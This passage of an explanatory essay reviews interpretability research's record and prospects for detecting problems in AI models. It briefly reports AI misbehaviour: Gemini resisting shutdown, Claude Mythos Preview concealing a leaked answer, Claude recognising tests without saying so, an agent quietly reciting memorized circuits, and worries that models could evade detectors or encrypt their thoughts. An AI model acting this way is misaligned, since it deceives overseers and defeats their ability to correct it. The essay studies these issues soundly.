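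Segerie predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a model, it would probably have found it through ordinary prompting. The cases since then mostly fit this. DeepMind's researchers explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading what it wrote, and the best tools in *AuditBench* worked with the target model's inputs and outputs. In the leaked-answer case, Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning had already revealed the concealment.

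Test awareness that a model doesn't mention is the main exception. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for it in Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time, though in most of them the model hardly ever said so. These descriptions can include invented details, so the exact rates are uncertain, but researchers could not have got this evidence by reading the transcripts.

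### Usable advances, and how each side counts

Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025) gives a much more favourable account of the record. In 2013, a new way of seeing what an image classifier responds to led two researchers to a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads helped other researchers improve state space models, a rival design to the transformer. Study of how transformers represent word order led to methods that helped make today's very long prompts possible.

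These benefits are real, but they are mostly gains in model capability. Segerie had listed this as a possible harm of interpretability, since faster progress leaves less time for safety work. Potts also counts informal analysis, including intuition and trial and error, as interpretability. With a definition that wide, almost any improvement that began with somebody studying a network can count as a success.

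Potts concedes that he has no success story on safety. He gives the example of the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped anyone foresee or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on behavioural tests in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

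Hendrycks and Hiscott are selective too. Their list includes saliency maps, which were never an attempt to reverse-engineer a network. It leaves out the work on modular addition, which has held up well, and the hidden-objective game that Anthropic had described two months earlier. As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, which they use in their own work and which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons. They list several things it has achieved, such as more honest models, but don't compare it with simpler methods as strictly as others have compared SAEs. In *AxBench*, a closely related method, steering with a difference between average activations, did far worse than prompting.

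A method can also fall out of favor because its results, even if correct, were narrower than people thought. Nanda gave an example in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. In a study known as ROME, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the stored fact. Later work suggested the edit had instead added a much stronger record that overrode the old one. If a user said they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered Rome.

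The original study still showed that the model draws conclusions from a stored fact. But the difference between suppressing and deleting knowledge matters to a developer who wants to remove knowledge of bioweapons before releasing a model, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover. Nanda thinks machine unlearning has mostly achieved suppression. Hendrycks and Hiscott count making models unlearn dangerous concepts among the successes of representation engineering, and Nanda's view casts doubt on that claim.

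Neither side says how many projects it considered, so readers can't calculate a success rate from their lists. The lists do support the narrower conclusion that early descriptions tend to overstate what a method reveals.

### The latest wave of excitement

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons make sense on their own. For years, researchers had illustrated the opposite view with a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects V shapes. He explains many other odd combinations as extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

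In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Some of this gain may come from a change in standards. Nanda objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported. Zvi Mowshowitz also warns against comparing the 1.7% directly with the 90% that Cammarata estimates for a newer model.

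Cammarata's colleagues followed with a technical paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In one test, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen parts of each layer and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. An explanation of how the model processes a given word might therefore need to cover only about 8% of those neurons.

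The test used a single model. Later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied it to 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew about 35-fold, so the number needed for each token still grew about 20-fold. A larger model can therefore need a smaller share of its neurons for each token and still leave many more neurons to explain.

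Nanda's other objection is about completeness. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks, and nobody would learn this from the two labels. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) says researchers took up reverse engineering partly to explain and predict harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A small average rise in loss on ordinary text can't show whether the discarded neurons matter in such situations. Even *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay that takes Cammarata's hopes seriously, says the field is very far from solving interpretability.

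### A race with a deadline

People who agree that understanding is incomplete still disagree about what to do next. In April 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5–10 years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them in total ignorance of how they work.

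Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had traced only a few circuits, by hand, and he expected there to be millions. He urged other companies and academics to do more interpretability research. He also wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, so that they could use part of that time for interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

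Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, several years before the earliest date in Amodei's forecast. Audits of frontier models make it hard to judge how close the company is, because nobody has a full list of those models' problems to check the findings against. In auditing games, the findings can be checked against secrets planted in the model, and the results suggest that the goal is still some way off. In *AuditBench*, the tools that read models' internals gave small average gains at best.

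### Narrower aims at DeepMind

Nanda's team at DeepMind responded to the same time pressure by setting less ambitious goals. After spending much of 2024 on SAEs, the team judged that its measures of progress were poor. It had tried to make reconstructions more accurate with fewer active features, but didn't know how accurate they needed to be for any purpose. The researchers learned more when they tested SAEs on specific tasks and found that simpler methods did better. By late 2025 they thought near-complete reverse engineering was far out of reach, though they didn't rule it out, and they turned to safety tasks that they could test on current models.

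In his summary of the July interview, Wiblin writes that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda himself is less dramatic in the interview. He doesn't expect any safety method to provide certainty, but thinks a fairly reliable way of finding deceptive AI would be extremely useful alongside other safeguards. According to Wiblin, Nanda used to think interpretability had a low chance of enormous success, and now sees a high chance of medium-sized success.

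One commenter on the DeepMind team's change of strategy worried that much of AI safety research had stopped trying to solve the alignment problem. He considered the team's approach more principled than most of the work he was criticising, but saw it as a further step toward small improvements. He also argued that important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton, he said, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, and would have done worse if he had considered only projects likely to prove useful within ten years.

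Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Chinchilla study, replied that many people sincerely believe small improvements can greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the vast majority of progress in the world comes from such improvements, so anyone who thinks they could be enough should generally prefer them. He and the commenter therefore disagree mainly about whether the danger can be reduced bit by bit. Shah's argument fails if a dangerous AI system would get past every partial safeguard, but the commenter is wrong to call this approach giving up if each safeguard catches some failures that the others miss. The DeepMind team itself wants some of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven research, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

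### The case for staying ambitious

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger. A programmer without one can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, which takes many experiments and can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and the programmer often discovers several false assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help similarly when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may or may not be scheming.

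He also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's, and that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. He compares using a method without that knowledge to changing a program's settings at random until it seems to run.

Both arguments describe what full understanding would offer, but so far researchers have come close to it only in tiny networks. The evidence that explanations carry over to new systems is mixed. Induction heads appear in many language models, but small networks trained on the same sums learned either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and researchers have to train new SAEs for each new model. One of Gao's readers, who supports his programme, thinks a direction is promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The work is easy to defend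 by that standard, but it may be too slow for the deadline that worries Amodei.

### From finding a problem to fixing it

Finding a problem inside a model doesn't remove it. Segerie quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of optimistic AI alignment plans: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds deceptive thoughts, the training rewards both honesty and any way of thinking the detector can't read. Another of Gao's readers fears that an advanced AI might encrypt its thoughts.

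Nate Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness*, which Segerie summarises, that a system can behave deceptively even if no single part of it is dangerous. The deception may arise from how harmless abilities interact with one another and with the outside world. In that case, there may be no part that researchers could remove to stop the deception, even if they can see every part clearly.

Both arguments apply more to some fixes than to others. Developers can correct faulty training examples, such as those that led Claude Opus 4.6 to answer in Russian, without rewarding the model for hiding anything. But this only works if someone can recognise the cause in the data. Fixing a problem inside the model can be harder, as the unpredictable effects of steering Mythos Preview showed.

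### Comparing the speeds

The obvious ways to measure whether interpretability is keeping up are misleading. The table shows the size of some published circuits.

| Year | Behaviour | Model | Size of circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Naming who receives a gift | GPT-2 small | 26 heads |
| 2023 | Greater-than comparisons | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs |
| 2023 | Choosing an answer's letter | Chinchilla 70B | 32 heads, 13 MLPs |
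| 2024 | Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads |
| 2024 | Naming the colours of objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads |
| 2024 | Tracking what is in each box | LLaMA 7B | 64 heads |
| 2025 | Various simple tasks | Gao's weight-sparse models | About 6 channels and neurons |

Circuit sizes show no clear trend, and it isn't obvious whether larger or smaller circuits would be progress. A larger circuit may explain more of a behaviour or may only contain more unnecessary components. The units also differ, since Gao counts single channels instead of whole heads.

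The largest network counted as fully explained seems to be smaller now than in 2023, because ARC has set a stricter standard for a full explanation. Nanda and colleagues reported a full account of their modular-addition transformers in 2023, but in 2026 ARC could not fully explain a smaller network, with 432 parameters.

Models' abilities have grown quickly by comparison. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) describes an index Anthropic uses to track how much of its research is done by AI systems. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction, under human oversight. The share of work it led rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area, and Anthropic was measuring its own product.

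The 432 parameters and the 26% can't be converted to a common unit, so comparing them doesn't show that interpretability has lost the race. The same problem arises with another common measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks that models can complete. If a new model can do four-hour tasks and the old one could do only one-hour tasks, the new model does not necessarily have four times as many mechanisms to explain. It may be the same size as the old one but better trained. A safety team may also need to understand only a few of its mechanisms, or just to detect when one of them is active.

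A fairer comparison would test interpretability tools on each new generation of models and record what share of known problems they find, with a fixed limit on false alarms. If that share fell as models improved, the tools would be falling behind. Most results so far come from different models, tasks and standards, so they can't show such a trend. They do show that researchers are very far from completely explaining models as large as current ones. Partial tools are closer to keeping pace, and researchers already use them on frontier models.

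### Whether automation can close the gap

Even if researchers knew how to explain a frontier model, it would be too large to explain by hand. One safety researcher estimated that a very good explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. Many of the field's long-term hopes therefore depend on AI systems doing this work.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such a system with Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it 20 example prompts for a task and a circuit that human researchers had already found. For each part of the circuit, the agent repeated three steps:

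1. It analysed the results of its previous experiments.
2. It wrote down three to five hypotheses about what the part does.
3. It chose new experiments, such as activation patching on prompts it had written itself.

The agent needed about 14 experiments per part on average. Claude then grouped the parts with similar jobs, and another language model compared the results with the published explanations of six circuits. The agent came reasonably close to the human experts. But it did no better overall than a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go.

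The researchers then found problems with the scoring, because some of the published explanations were doubtful. One study had labelled a head in a small Pythia model a previous-token head, but on 150 other texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately could lose marks.

Claude had also seen some of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could recite the circuit for the sentences about John and Mary, including the positions of individual heads. It never mentioned during the test that it already knew the circuit, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper, so the researchers could easily have missed this. For another task, it guessed, without any data, an explanation similar to the published one.

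To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

$$\text{result}=(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}.$$

Claude's accuracy fell clearly once the noise level $\alpha$ rose above 0.7, so it must have been using the data. Below that, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude could still detect the pattern or because it had memorized the answer.

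Haklay and colleagues then proposed a score that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers exchanged the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that decide what it copies (OV). For each exchange, they measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). The distance between two heads is

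$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right).$$

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The standard measure of this is the silhouette score,

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is a head's average distance from its own group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, the score is 0.6. For the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 small, the human experts' groups scored 0.21 on average, the agent's 0.03 and random groups −0.28.

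This score avoids the problem of unreliable answer keys, but it only tests whether heads belong together. An agent could sort every head correctly, give each group the wrong explanation, and still score well. The experiment also tested only one stage of the work, since people had already chosen the behaviours and found the circuits.

Tests based on prediction are more promising. Tigges and colleagues used agents to write descriptions of individual neurons, then checked whether the descriptions could predict when each neuron would be active. An agent can't pass such a test by reciting a published paper. But the test can still miss how neurons work together, which is why Nanda objected to relying on neuron labels.

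Automation can also speed up the development of more capable models. According to Business Today, Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work of all kinds. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. If agents speed up interpretability and capabilities research equally, interpretability will not catch up. It would need a larger share of the effort, or to benefit more from automation than capabilities research does. A greater benefit from automation is most plausible for tasks such as describing neurons, where a computer can check each answer.
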